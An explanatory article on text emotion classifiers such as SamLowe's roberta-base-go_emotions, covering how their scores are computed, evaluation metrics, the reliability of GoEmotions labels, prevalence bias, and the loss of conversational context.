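# Emotion classifiers for text and their reliability as automated judges of language models

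## What is an emotion classifier, and what does its label mean?

An emotion classifier is a language model that assigns labels such as anger, fear or joy to a piece of text, each with a score between 0 and 1. Developers make one by further training a general-purpose model on texts that people have labelled by hand. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024) calls this branch of language technology emotion analysis. In the 154 papers it reviews, "emotion recognition", "emotion detection" and "emotion classification" are close to synonyms. Sentiment analysis is a coarser task that sorts text into positive and negative, whereas an emotion classifier should also tell anger from sadness.

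Researchers have mostly applied emotion analysis to conversations, but also to fiction, customer emails, posts about mental health and central bank statements. Some now apply it to text that AI models wrote. Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Mental Health*, scored 2,880 answers that eight AI models gave to questions about depression, anxiety and stress. Much of the appeal of classifiers is that they take little compute. In *roberta-base-go_emotions on Ascend NPU*, zkx_ measured about 46 texts a second for one popular classifier on an ordinary processor, so a million short texts would take about six hours.

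### From text to label

That popular classifier is *roberta-base-go_emotions*, which a developer with the username SamLowe published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Its model card, or documentation page, shows about 842,000 downloads in one month.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. It breaks up rare words but keeps common ones whole, so each word in the card's sample sentence, "I am not having a great day", becomes one token. The model accepts at most 512 tokens and the software drops the rest, so the end of a long document doesn't affect its scores.

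The tokens then enter an encoder, a neural network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) reflecting its use in that sentence. Here the encoder is RoBERTa-base, which researchers at Facebook released in 2019. It was pretrained, meaning that they had already trained it to predict hidden words in a large body of English text. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers, and each layer updates every token's vector of 768 numbers using the other tokens' vectors. The vector for "great" in the sample sentence therefore depends on the "not" three words earlier. A program that only counted emotional words would score the sentence as happy because it contains "great".

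One vector, which sits at a marker in front of the first word, stands for the whole text. Call it h. A classification layer converts it into one number per label:

z = Wh + b

In SamLowe's model, W is a 28 by 768 grid of weights, b is a list of 28 offsets, and z is a list of 28 raw scores, or logits, one for each label. A logit can be any number. Developers commonly convert logits to scores between 0 and 1 in one of two ways, and the choice determines whether the model can assign several emotions to the same text.

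The softmax function makes the labels compete:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here pₖ is the score of label k, and the sum runs over all the labels, so the scores always add up to 1. The sigmoid function treats every label as its own yes-or-no question:

pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ))

Suppose a text gets logits of 2 for joy, 1 for surprise and −2 for anger. Softmax turns them into 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the text is labeled joy. The sigmoid turns the same logits into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.12, and the text is labeled both joy and surprise.

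Training sets the weights. The developer shows the model labelled texts, computes a loss (a number that grows as the scores depart from the human labels) and adjusts W, b and usually the encoder too so as to reduce it. With softmax the loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the label that people gave the text and 0 for the others. Only the score of the correct label matters directly. In the example above the loss is 0.33 if the correct label is joy and 4.33 if it is anger. With the sigmoid, the developer averages a separate loss over all K labels, the binary cross-entropy:

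L = −(1/K) Σₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

The second term penalises a high score for an absent emotion. The loss is 0.19 if people labelled the text with joy and surprise, but 0.52 if they chose joy alone, because the surprise score of 0.73 then counts as an error. SamLowe trained the model in this second way, in three passes over the GoEmotions dataset. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) describe the dataset in *GoEmotions*, for which they had people label Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral".

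A Hugging Face model card for a compressed version of the same model lists scores for a comment about software, "ONNX is seriously fast for small batches. Impressive". Admiration gets 0.920, approval 0.056, neutral 0.043 and gratitude 0.015. These four scores alone add up to more than 1, which is possible with sigmoid scores. Inverting the sigmoid gives logits of about 2.4 for admiration, −2.8 for approval and −3.1 for neutral.

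To turn scores into labels, the user sets a threshold, the score above which a label counts as present. SamLowe's model card describes 0.5 as typical, and at that threshold the software sentence is labeled only as admiration. The threshold is not part of the trained model. When zkx_ adapted the model to a different chip, they set the default to 0.3, so a text with an anger score of 0.4 is labeled as anger there but not at 0.5. If no score passes the threshold, a sigmoid model assigns no label. With softmax, users generally take the highest score, so every text gets a label, even if none fits.

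### Three families of public models

Two other sets of models appear regularly in research. Jochen Hartmann published j-hartmann's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base* in 2022. It uses a smaller, faster relative of RoBERTa and softmax scores. For "I love this!" it gives joy 0.977, and the other six labels share the remaining 0.023. Cardiff NLP, the natural language processing group at Cardiff University, built its models for tweets. Its *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Emotion Recognition* also uses softmax and has four labels. A later model, *twitter-roberta-base-emotion-latest*, has eleven labels and scores each one separately. Its model card includes a tweet in which an American football fan calls most of the league's coaching inept and cheers for a team. The model gives joy 0.97, anger 0.87, disgust 0.79 and optimism 0.61. A softmax model cannot produce these scores, because at most one of its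 scores can exceed 0.5.

| Model | Label inventory | Training data | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamLowe | 27 emotions and neutral | GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | Sigmoid |
| j-hartmann | Anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise, neutral | Nearly 20,000 texts from six datasets: tweets, Reddit comments, student self-reports, TV dialogue | Softmax |
| Cardiff NLP, older model | Anger, joy, optimism, sadness | About 58 million unlabelled tweets, then labelled tweets from the TweetEval benchmark | Softmax |
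| Cardiff NLP, newer model | Anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, love, optimism, pessimism, sadness, surprise, trust | 154 million unlabelled tweets, then the labelled TweetEmotion set | Sigmoid |

Hartmann drew 2,811 texts for each of the seven labels, which keeps common emotions from outnumbering rare ones. All six datasets include anger, joy and sadness, but only three include disgust and only three include neutral texts, none of which are student self-reports. A model trained on this mixture could learn some characteristics of a source's texts along with the emotion.

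A classifier can only choose from a fixed list of emotions, called its label inventory, which limits what its results can mean. The older Cardiff model's only labels are joy, optimism, anger and sadness, so it assigns one of these even to fearful or neutral text.

### Why the inventories differ

Several of the lists come from psychological theories that were not developed for labelling text. The most common list is the psychologist Paul Ekman's six "basic emotions", which are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) traces them to research on facial expressions, in which Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen concluded from a field study that facial displays of fundamental emotions are innate. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues object that Ekman was asking which emotions are basic, not which are useful to detect.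 They point out that guilt and loneliness both fall under sadness, though the two feelings have little in common. The list also has only one clearly positive emotion.

Robert Plutchik's list of eight primary emotions adds anticipation and trust to Ekman's six. The newer Cardiff model uses those eight plus love, optimism and pessimism.

Other researchers rate each text on continuous scales instead of assigning it to a category. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to agitated. Many add dominance, the degree to which a person feels in control. Fury and elation are both high in arousal but at opposite ends of valence. Buechel and Hahn's *EmoBank* (2017) is a large collection of sentences rated this way. A model trained on it predicts numbers on the scales, so users who want a word like "anger" have to decide which scores count as anger.

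Demszky and colleagues wanted a set of labels that covered the emotions in Reddit comments with little overlap. Since they knew of no research that had identified the main emotion categories for text, they took candidates from studies of video and speech, and let the raters who labelled the comments suggest more. According to Google Research's *GoEmotions* announcement, the team considered 56 categories in all and dropped those that raters seldom chose, could not tell apart from similar emotions, or found hard to detect in text.

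Researchers often compare a 28-label model with a seven-label one by merging the 28 labels into the seven. In a typical scheme, described in a model card on Hugging Face, annoyance and disapproval become anger, and curiosity and confusion become surprise. Twelve labels, including caring, approval and desire, become joy. If the 28-label model labels "I want my money back" as desire, this scheme counts it as joy. The label "joy" can therefore cover quite different sets of texts in two papers.

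### How researchers measure a classifier

To test a classifier, researchers compare its labels with gold labels, the human labels they treat as correct. For example, people might mark 100 of 1,000 comments as angry, and a classifier might flag 80 as angry, including 60 of those 100.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really have the label, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of texts with the label that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the label that the classifier flags, here 20 of 900, or about 2%. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. When SamLowe lowered the threshold for anger from 0.5 to 0.15, recall rose from 0.38 to 0.60 and precision fell from 0.65 to 0.45.

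F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.67 in the example. It is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro F1 is the average of F1 over all labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. SamLowe's model has a macro F1 of 0.45, which gives equal weight to its F1 of 0.92 for gratitude (352 test examples) and its F1 of 0 for grief (6 test examples).

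Simple accuracy, the share of correct decisions, overstates how well a classifier performs when an emotion is rare. Accuracy in the example is 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the observed agreement between two annotators, subtracting the agreement expected by chance given how often each uses the label, and dividing by the maximum possible gain over chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, chance agreement is 0.836, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or 0.63.

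Prevalence is the share of texts in a collection that carry a label, which is 10% in the example. Precision changes with prevalence even when the classifier stays the same. If only 10 of another 1,000 comments are angry, the same classifier, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 2.2%, will flag about 6 of those 10 and about 22 of the other 990. Precision drops from 0.75 to 0.21, and the flagged share is 2.8%, nearly three times the true share of 1%.

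Two further measures concern the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. Discrimination is how well the scores rank texts that have an emotion above texts that lack it. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random text with the emotion scores higher than a random text without it. If two angry texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two calm ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the angry text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is how well the scores work as probabilities. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 texts that score 0.7 for anger are angry. Halving all of its scores would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC, so a classifier can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated.

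### Whose emotion does the label record?

Each of these measures depends on the gold label, and the people who supplied it could have had at least three kinds of emotion in mind. Suppose a customer has waited three weeks for a refund and, when an agent finally confirms it, types "Thank you, good to have that settled." The customer is still annoyed, and annoyance is the felt emotion. The words convey gratitude, which is the expressed emotion. An outsider reading the chat thinks the customer is relieved, and relief is the perceived emotion.

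Real customer-service chats show similar gaps. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants labelled their own emotions in their messages, and outside annotators labelled the same messages. Of the messages that at least one side labelled with gratitude, 56% got that label only from the annotator. For desire, the figure was 91%. The researchers suspect that annotators relied on phrases such as "thank you" and "want". Annotators mostly missed the fear, relief and admiration that participants reported.

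Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, measured all three on social media posts that combine text and an image. They collected 7,200 posts from 1,101 authors, who named the emotion they had felt during the event behind the post and the emotion they had expressed in the post. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers per post tried to infer the authors' answers. The main felt and expressed emotions differed in about one post in ten, from 2% for posts expressing joy to 15% for disgust. Individual readers matched the authors' expressed emotion with a macro F1 of 0.47, and the majority vote of three readers did barely better, at 0.48. Readers matched one another more closely, at 0.57. So readers partly share the same errors, and adding more readers will not average those errors away.

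Some of the missing information was never in the post. Bagdon and colleagues also asked readers to describe the event they thought lay behind each post. Readers' macro F1 was 0.61 in the quarter of cases where their descriptions were closest to the author's, and 0.34 in the quarter where they were furthest off. Models also did better with a description of the event. A model trained on the posts reached 0.51, and one given the author's description of the event instead of the post's text reached 0.60.

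Agreement is weaker still with a longer list of labels. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label 729 of their own posts with the GoEmotions inventory and had others label the same posts. Cohen's kappa between writers and outsiders ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Outsiders who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did somewhat better than those who did not, with a macro F1 of 0.32 against 0.28. The writers ticked the emotions they believed the post expressed, so the low figures reflect a failure to recover what they meant to convey. The figures are weaker evidence about whether outsiders can tell what writers privately felt.

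Most training labels come from readers. For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues asked raters for the emotions "expressed by the writer", but the raters saw each comment without its author or forum, so their labels record the emotion they perceived. SamLowe's classifier was trained to predict these labels. Hartmann's was trained on a less uniform mix of six datasets. In one, students recalled occasions when they had felt a given emotion, so the label is the felt emotion. In another, a collection of tweets, the labels come from the writers' own hashtags. The training does not distinguish either kind of label from readers' impressions.

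A fourth candidate is the emotion that a text evokes in its reader, which *EmoBank* covers separately from the writer's. An insult may express contempt and evoke shame. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), which presents a collection of labelled news headlines, cites Buechel and Hahn's finding that annotators agree more closely when they work from the reader's perspective. Higher agreement makes the labels more consistent, but it does not bring them closer to what the writer felt.

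An anger score of 0.8 from SamLowe's model is, at best, an estimate of how likely raters like those behind GoEmotions would be to call the text angry. For most human writing, researchers could in principle check the score against the writer's own account, as Bagdon and colleagues did.

An emotion label describes a text and does not show that the language model that wrote it feels anything. The classifier receives only the words, so it gives the same sentence the same score whether a frightened person, a novelist or a chatbot wrote it. In the study of mental health answers, Varastehnezhad and colleagues found an average fear score of 0.974 for replies about anxiety. Among the three conditions, replies about depression scored highest for sadness and replies about stress scored highest for optimism. The subject matter most likely explains these scores. An answer that explains anxiety has to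 mention worry, panic and dread, but it may do so in a calm tone.

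## How accurate are the classifiers, and how good are the labels they learn from?

Developers usually test an emotion classifier on examples held out from the dataset used to train it, so the same group of people labels both the training and test examples. GoEmotions is a good dataset for studying the consequences because Demszky and colleagues published every rater's choices along with the combined labels.

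### How GoEmotions came about

The comments come from a Reddit archive covering 2005 to January 2019. Demszky and colleagues removed comments with offensive or adult terms but kept milder swearing because they considered it central to negative emotion. They kept only comments of 3 to 30 tokens. To balance the emotions better, they used a pilot model trained on about 2,200 labelled comments to exclude forums with too many neutral comments and cap the number of comments per predicted emotion. The average share of negative comments in a forum rose from 19% to 27%. The share of angry comments in GoEmotions is therefore not an estimate of how common anger is on Reddit.

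The 82 raters were native English speakers from India. Three of them labelled each comment, selecting every emotion they were reasonably confident the text expressed, or neutral if they were sure of none. They could also mark a comment as too hard to label. If no two of the three shared a label, two more raters labelled the comment.

To get gold labels, the team kept only the labels that at least two raters had chosen. This left 54,263 of the 58,009 comments with at least one label, which the team split into 43,410 for training, 5,426 for adjusting models and 5,427 for the final test. The team left out the other 3,746, so the test omits the comments that raters disagreed about most.

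Under the two-vote rule, an emotion chosen by two raters becomes the gold label, even when there are five raters and two votes are not a majority. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski gives the example "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One rater chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the last approval and desire. Only approval has two votes, so it becomes the gold label, although three of the five raters did not choose it. A classifier that answered "excitement" would lose points in a test.

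### How far the raters agreed

At least two raters shared a label on 94% of comments, and at least three did on 31%. The 94% figure depends heavily on the extra raters. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) counts 211,225 individual ratings in the released data, or about 3.6 per comment. Each comment had either three or five raters, so roughly three in ten comments must have needed the extra two. This means that at least two of the first three raters shared a label on only about 70% of comments.

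Some of the matches are also due to chance. Neutral makes up 26% of all the labels. If five raters each picked neutral at random 26% of the time, two or more of them would agree on it for 39% of comments. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter count and found that all raters chose the same emotion on 13.6% of comments, agreed in part on 80.0% and had no emotion in common on 6.3%.

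Cohen's kappa measures how much raters agree, corrected for chance. Demszky and colleagues calculated it for each label, using two randomly drawn ratings per comment. It was 0.75 for gratitude and 0.56 for love, but 0.19 for annoyance and 0.10 for grief. The mean across labels was 0.29. *Emo Pillars* (2025) compares this figure with the 0.37 its own annotators reached on an easier multiple-choice task. Raters agreed most on emotions that a single word often signals, such as gratitude ("thanks") and amusement ("lol").

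Part of the disagreement between raters comes from how they use the labels more than from the comments themselves. Öhman and colleagues compared each rater with the others who had seen the same comments. Most raters ticked close to the average number of labels, but one ticked nearly two more per comment than the rest. Raters also differed in how they separated similar emotions. Some tended to tick anger and annoyance together and others kept them apart, even after the researchers accounted for how many labels each person used overall. Individual raters marked between 0% and 12.6% of their comments as very unclear.

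### Surge AI's check of the labels

In 2022 Surge AI, a data-labelling company, announced that 30% of GoEmotions was "severely mislabeled", and The Next Web (2022) and others repeated the claim. The company's own workers had checked whether the original emotion labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate, and found what the company called strong errors in 308. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the sample size is not the main problem with the estimate.

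Several of the labels Surge AI criticized are hard to defend. The dataset labels "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance, the sarcastic "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love, and "These 2 are repulsive little kids" as approval. Surge AI blamed the choice of raters, who it thought did not know American slang, politics and Reddit jokes. Demszky and colleagues had cited research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. But those speakers were judging tone of voice, so the research is weak evidence that the raters would understand memes.

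Surge AI also blamed the missing context. Its example is "his traps hide the fucking sun", a comment from a bodybuilding forum that admires a man's trapezius muscles. The dataset labels it as neutral and anger. Neither the raters nor a classifier that receives only the comment could know where it came from, so the label is a defensible reading of the text even though it is wrong in context.

The 30% figure warrants caution, partly because Surge AI sells labelling services (Diebold, 2022, *5 Q's for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI*). The company did not report how many workers checked each comment or how often they agreed with one another. The workers also judged existing labels rather than labelling the comments blind, which could have made them more forgiving or, if they expected errors, less so.

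A more basic objection is that people can reasonably read the same comment differently. Öhman and colleagues argue against treating all such variation as error, and *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reaches a similar view after relabelling lines of dialogue. The mean kappa for GoEmotions is 0.29, so a new panel would dispute many of its labels even if nobody had been careless. But Surge AI's workers only had to judge whether a label was reasonably accurate. Someone who would have picked annoyance could still accept anger, but it is hard to see how anyone could read the remark about the two children as approving.

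The 31% figure is therefore best read as the share of labels that one group of American Reddit users found unreasonable. It includes mistakes, missing context and real differences of interpretation, in unknown proportions. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) also notes that such differences are hard to tell from errors. SamLowe, who does not sell labels, also suspects that ambiguity and mistakes in the training data hold the model back.

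Automatic data cleaning runs into the same difficulty. Common methods treat examples as mislabelled if a model's loss on them stays high during training. Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, point out that on subjective data such examples may be minority opinions, although they also expect some mistakes from tired raters, who could have thousands of comments to label. When they split individual GoEmotions ratings by loss, 53% of the low-loss group and 49% of the high-loss group matched the majority, so loss is a poor guide to which ratings most people would reject.

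A small experiment in *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) used a large language model to reconsider suspicious labels. It changed the labels of 31 GoEmotions training comments, and a classifier trained on the revised data did slightly better on all three measures. The same procedure made results worse on another dataset. The number of changed labels cannot be used to estimate how many labels are wrong overall, because the researchers selected suspicious cases.

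The raters' consistent mistakes are a particular problem because they don't lower a classifier's test score. If the raters usually labelled friendly swearing as annoyance, the model will learn to do the same. The test labels come from the same raters, so a classifier scores higher by repeating their mistake than by recognising the friendliness.

### What a majority vote discards

GoEmotions keeps labels with two votes, but many researchers use a strict majority. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, examined what this throws away. Suppose two of five raters see anger in a comment. The majority vote records no anger, exactly as if none of the five had seen any. The researchers measure the lost disagreement with the variance of the votes:

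σ² = n₁n₀ / n²

Here n₁ raters chose the label, n₀ did not, and n is the total. If two of five raters choose the label, the variance is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, and if none do, it is zero.

Voting can also produce inconsistent labels, even when each rater is consistent. If the same phrase appears in two comments that go to different raters, most of the first group may find it offensive while most of the second do not. A model trained on the combined labels has to treat this inconsistency as noise, because the vote has removed the information about which rater gave which label.

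Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model with one shared BERT encoder and a separate output layer for each rater, then combined the predicted labels by vote. On six of the GoEmotions emotions, it beat a model trained on majority labels for only two, joy and sadness. Many raters had provided little training data, since 29 of the 82 had labelled fewer than 1,000 training comments and six had labelled fewer than 100. With only the 53 raters who had labelled the most comments, the new model beat the majority-label model on four of the six emotions, though the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

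On GoEmotions, modelling each rater did little for accuracy but gave a better indication of which comments people would disagree about. The spread of the predicted votes followed the real disagreement among raters more closely than two standard measures of a model's confidence did, except for joy in the full dataset.

Storing the share of votes for each emotion preserves more information than storing only the majority label, but still loses some. Öhman and colleagues give the example of a passage with some votes for fear and fewer for anticipation. The annotators who chose anticipation may have seen it as well as fear or instead of fear, and the vote shares can be identical in both cases.

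A classifier trained on combined labels still learns some of the disagreement among raters. Inoshita and colleagues compared the scores of SamLowe's model with the spread of the raters' choices on 2,000 comments, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The divergence averaged 0.30 overall and 0.10 on comments where the raters were unanimous. The model also tended to be less certain where raters were more divided (correlation 0.47). These results probably overstate how well the model matches raters on new comments, because the researchers sampled from the whole dataset and the model had trained on most of the comments with gold labels.

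### Scores on the test set

Demszky and colleagues published the first result in 2020. They trained BERT-base, a predecessor of RoBERTa, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.46 on the 28 labels. An older type of network that processes a text word by word reached 0.41. BERT often confused similar emotions, such as nervousness and fear, so it did better with coarser labels. Its macro F1 was 0.64 when the researchers merged the emotions into Ekman's six plus neutral, and 0.69 when they used only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral.

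A much simpler method comes close to BERT on the full list of GoEmotions labels. Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021), in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, fitted a logistic regression to weighted word counts, which ignore word order. Its macro F1 was 0.47, against 0.48 for their best BERT model. BERT had a larger lead, 0.57 to 0.53, on micro F1, which pools all the decisions and so gives common labels more weight. A classifier can therefore make many of its correct predictions on GoEmotions from individual words. For example, the high scores for gratitude probably depend largely on the word "thanks".

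Writers' own labels are harder to predict, and the same study gives a rough idea of how much. The best micro F1 was 0.21 on Vent, a social network whose users tag their posts with their emotional state, though part of the drop must come from the longer list of 88 emotions.

SamLowe's model has about the same macro F1 as the original BERT model, but it misses more emotions and raises fewer false alarms. Averaged over the labels, its precision is 0.58 and its recall 0.40 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.40 and 0.63 for the BERT model. SamLowe's model gets all 28 label decisions right on 47% of test comments.

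SamLowe also searched for the threshold that gave each label its highest F1, which raised macro F1 from 0.45 to 0.54. The table shows some of the labels, with agreement between raters for comparison.

| Label | Test comments | Kappa between raters | Precision at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 | F1 at 0.5 | Tuned threshold | Tuned F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 352 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
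| Amusement | 264 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Love | 238 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Fear | 78 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Neutral | 1,787 | not given | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Joy | 161 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Sadness | 156 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Surprise | 141 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
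| Anger | 198 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Disgust | 123 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Annoyance | 320 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Realization | 145 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Pride | 16 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Relief | 11 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Grief | 6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The model generally does well where the raters agreed and poorly where they didn't. Having many examples isn't enough to make it accurate. Annoyance is one of the more common labels, with 320 test comments, but at the usual threshold the model identifies only one in six of them.

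A classifier can agree with the gold labels more than the raters agree with each other, so low agreement between raters does not set a strict ceiling on its performance. For anger, the precision and recall in the table imply a kappa of about 0.46 between the model and the gold labels, compared with 0.31 between two raters. Gold labels leave out choices that only one person made, so they contain less individual noise than a single rater's answers.

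### Why averages hide the rare emotions

At a threshold of 0.5, SamLowe's model detects none of the test comments labelled grief, pride or relief. It had few examples of these emotions to learn from. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 12,823 neutral comments, 88 relief, 51 pride and 39 grief among the training comments with exactly one label.

Some of the usual summary figures barely change when the model misses rare emotions. Its accuracy for grief is 99.9% because 5,421 of the 5,427 test comments contain none. An average weighted by label frequency is hardly better, since grief, pride and relief together make up 33 of the 6,329 gold labels in the test set, or 0.5%. Missing these emotions does lower macro F1, but the average of 0.45 alone doesn't show whether the model is mediocre at every emotion or good at some and useless for others.

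A few rare comments can also move macro F1 a long way. Grief, pride and relief account for nearly half of the improvement that SamLowe got from tuning the thresholds. With the tuned thresholds, the classifier correctly flagged only two comments for grief, seven for pride and seven for relief, and it wrongly flagged about 39 others for relief. If SamLowe chose the thresholds using the test comments, the tuned scores also somewhat overstate how well the classifier would do on new text.

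These scores are unstable. *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) repeated the original BERT experiment with more training, and F1 for grief rose from 0 to 0.46. The new model found three of the six grief comments in the test set. With so few comments, a 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 19% to 81%, and even a model that finds none of the six could have a true recall of nearly 40%. The test therefore gives users almost no evidence about how well either model detects grief.

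Results from 2025 and 2026 are somewhat higher. In *Emo Pillars*, a RoBERTa model trained first on a large set of examples generated by a language model, and then on GoEmotions, reached a macro F1 of 0.55 on the original test set. It improved on the 2020 baseline for most labels, but more than 40% of its gain in macro F1 came from grief and relief, which together have 17 test comments. Its F1 for neutral fell from 0.68 to 0.58.

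Lecourt, Croitoru and Todorov (2026), in *Linguistic Signatures for Enhanced Emotion Detection*, also reached 0.55. They gave RoBERTa extra information about the kinds of words in a comment, such as hostile words or words of moral approval. They report a 2.4-point improvement over a BERT score of 0.53 from earlier research. When they tried to reproduce that score, they got only 0.50, a three-point gap that is larger than the improvement. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.60 for a small network that uses text vectors from Google's Gemini embedding model, though perhaps not with the same test comments and labels.

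The threshold for assigning a label can affect a classifier's score as much as the choice of model. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested one BERT model on GoEmotions and found a macro F1 of 0.31 with a threshold of 0.5 for every label, 0.43 with a single tuned threshold and 0.45 with a separate threshold for each label. The researchers' improved model also reached 0.43, with the threshold at 0.5. Anyone comparing two published scores therefore needs to know how each team set its thresholds.

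### From flagged texts to prevalence

Researchers often want to know how common an emotion is in a collection, and don't need the label of any particular text. It is tempting to report the share of texts that the classifier flags. That share combines correct flags and false ones. If the prevalence of the emotion is p, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f, then:

flagged = p·s + (1 − p)·f

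A classifier flags some texts that have an emotion and some that lack it. When the emotion is rare, the false flags can outnumber the correct ones.

Suppose that s is 0.60 and f is 0.05, values chosen only for illustration, and that 2% of posts on one forum and 10% on another are angry. The table shows the result for both forums and for two more extreme cases.

| Truly angry | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are right |
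|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 20% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 57% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 2.5% | 32.5% | 92% |

The second forum has five times as much anger as the first, but the classifier flags only 1.7 times as many posts there. About four in five flags on the first forum are wrong.

Rearranging the formula shows why the difference shrinks:

flagged = f + p·(s − f)

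The classifier flags 5% of posts even if nobody is angry, and each additional percentage point of real anger raises the flagged share by only 0.55 points. Missed posts and false alarms cancel out only when the true share of angry posts, p, equals f/(1 − s + f), which is about 11% here. The classifier overestimates anger below that share and underestimates it above. A researcher who knows s and f for the texts under study can correct the estimate by solving the formula for p.

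The illustrative values are fairly close to real ones. At the tuned threshold for anger, SamLowe's model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false positive rate of about 2.7%. For annoyance, the figures are 0.62 and about 12%. Under the raters' gold labels, 5.9% of the 5,427 test comments express annoyance. The model flags about 2.0% of them at a threshold of 0.5 and about 15% at the threshold that gives the best F1. A researcher without the gold labels could report either figure as the share of comments that express annoyance.

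## What changes when the text is a conversation?

The raters for GoEmotions read each comment on its own. A classifier trained on their labels will also score chat messages, but it scores each one without using the messages that came before it.

### What a single message leaves out

Suppose two flatmates exchange six messages about their boiler. The table shows which of seven labels (Ekman's six emotions and neutral) a reader might give each message when reading it alone and when reading the messages in order.

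| Message | Read alone | Read in order |
|---|---|---|
| "The boiler has broken again." | Sadness | Sadness |
| "Oh, great." | Joy | Anger |
| "The landlord can send someone on Thursday." | Neutral | Neutral |
| "Thursday?" | Neutral | Surprise |
| "That's the earliest he can do." | Neutral | Neutral |
| "Fine." | Neutral | Anger |

The labels for the flatmate who brings the news are the same with or without context, but the labels for all three of the other flatmate's replies change. Without context, the second flatmate seems pleased in one reply and unmoved in the other two.

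Replies are hard to interpret out of context because people don't repeat what the other person has just said. A classifier that receives only "Fine." gives it the same scores every time, whether the writer is content, resigned or furious. More training data would only improve the classifier's estimate of which of these is most common.

Conversations are full of short replies. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) contains about 13,700 labelled lines from the American sitcom *Friends*, and about 42% of them have fewer than five words. A "yeah" or "okay" can express many emotions, and most models give such replies the most common label.

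Emotions also change often from one line to the next. In MELD's training set, Poria and colleagues counted 4,003 cases in which a character's emotion differed from the one in their previous line. Judging by the number of lines and speakers, that is more than half of all such pairs of lines, so a program that assumed each character's emotion had stayed the same would be wrong more often than right.

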